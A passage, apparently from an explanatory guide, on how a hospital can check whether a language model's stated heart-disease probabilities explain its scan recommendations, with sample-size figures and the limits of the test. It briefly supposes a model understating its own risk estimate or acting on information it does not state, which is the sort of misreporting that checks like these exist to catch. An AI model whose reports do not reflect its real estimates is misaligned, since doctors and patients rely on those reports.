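8. Edit a sample of cases. Remove a finding that the rationale cites, or add a misleading suggestion from a colleague, and record whether the probability, the decision and the rationale change.

The sufficiency test can need hundreds of patients, and repeated answers about the same patient don't increase the sample size. Suppose the model states similar probabilities for a group of patients and would scan half of them. If 40% of the patients it would scan are ill, compared with 20% of the others, about 160 patients are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. If the figures are 35% and 27%, it takes about 1,000.

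If the test fails, the hospital should repeat it using each patient's stated probability averaged over several answers. If the failure disappears, it was probably due to random variation in single answers. If it remains, the decisions contain information that the stated probabilities lack, and the hospital can use it. In the earlier example of 100 patients who all received a stated probability of 30%, a simple statistical model that combined this probability with the decision would estimate a risk of 67% for the patients the language model diagnosed and 14% for the others.

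If the test succeeds and the numbers are well calibrated, the hospital can apply its own threshold to them. It should repeat the procedure whenever the developer updates the model or the hospital changes its instructions.

### What the procedure would not detect

If stated probabilities are too low, the procedure can't show whether the model underestimates risk or understates its own estimate. A hospital can correct the numbers either way, but a developer who wants to fix the model would need to look inside the network.

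The sufficiency test will also miss an influence that affects the stated probability and the decision equally. If a misleading referral letter raises the stated probability from 20% to 60% and the model then recommends a scan, the probability and the decision are consistent. Editing cases can reveal such an influence, but only if someone thinks to check for it. The sufficiency test will also fail to detect that the model overlooked an important symptom if it did so both when stating the probability and when making the decision.

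Past records can distort the result too. If doctors scanned only the patients they suspected of having heart disease, the records may count unscanned patients as healthy when some were ill. A model that had learned to recognise which patients doctors suspect would then seem to have more information about who was ill than it stated. To avoid this, the hospital needs a group of patients who all had the scan, whether or not their doctors suspected heart disease.

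A test on all patients together can miss opposite errors in different groups. Among patients with a stated probability of 30%, the men the model would scan might be ill more often than the other men, while the reverse might be true of the women. These differences could cancel out in the combined result. Testing men and women separately would reveal the problem, but each group would have to be large enough for its own test.

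None of these checks can establish why the model made its recommendation for a particular patient. If a hospital found that stated probabilities explained the model's decisions well across 1,000 patients, the doctor would have good reason to take the 20% seriously. But she couldn't tell from it whether the model had relied on the faulty electrocardiogram. To find out, she would have to remove the electrocardiogram from the description and ask the model again several times.
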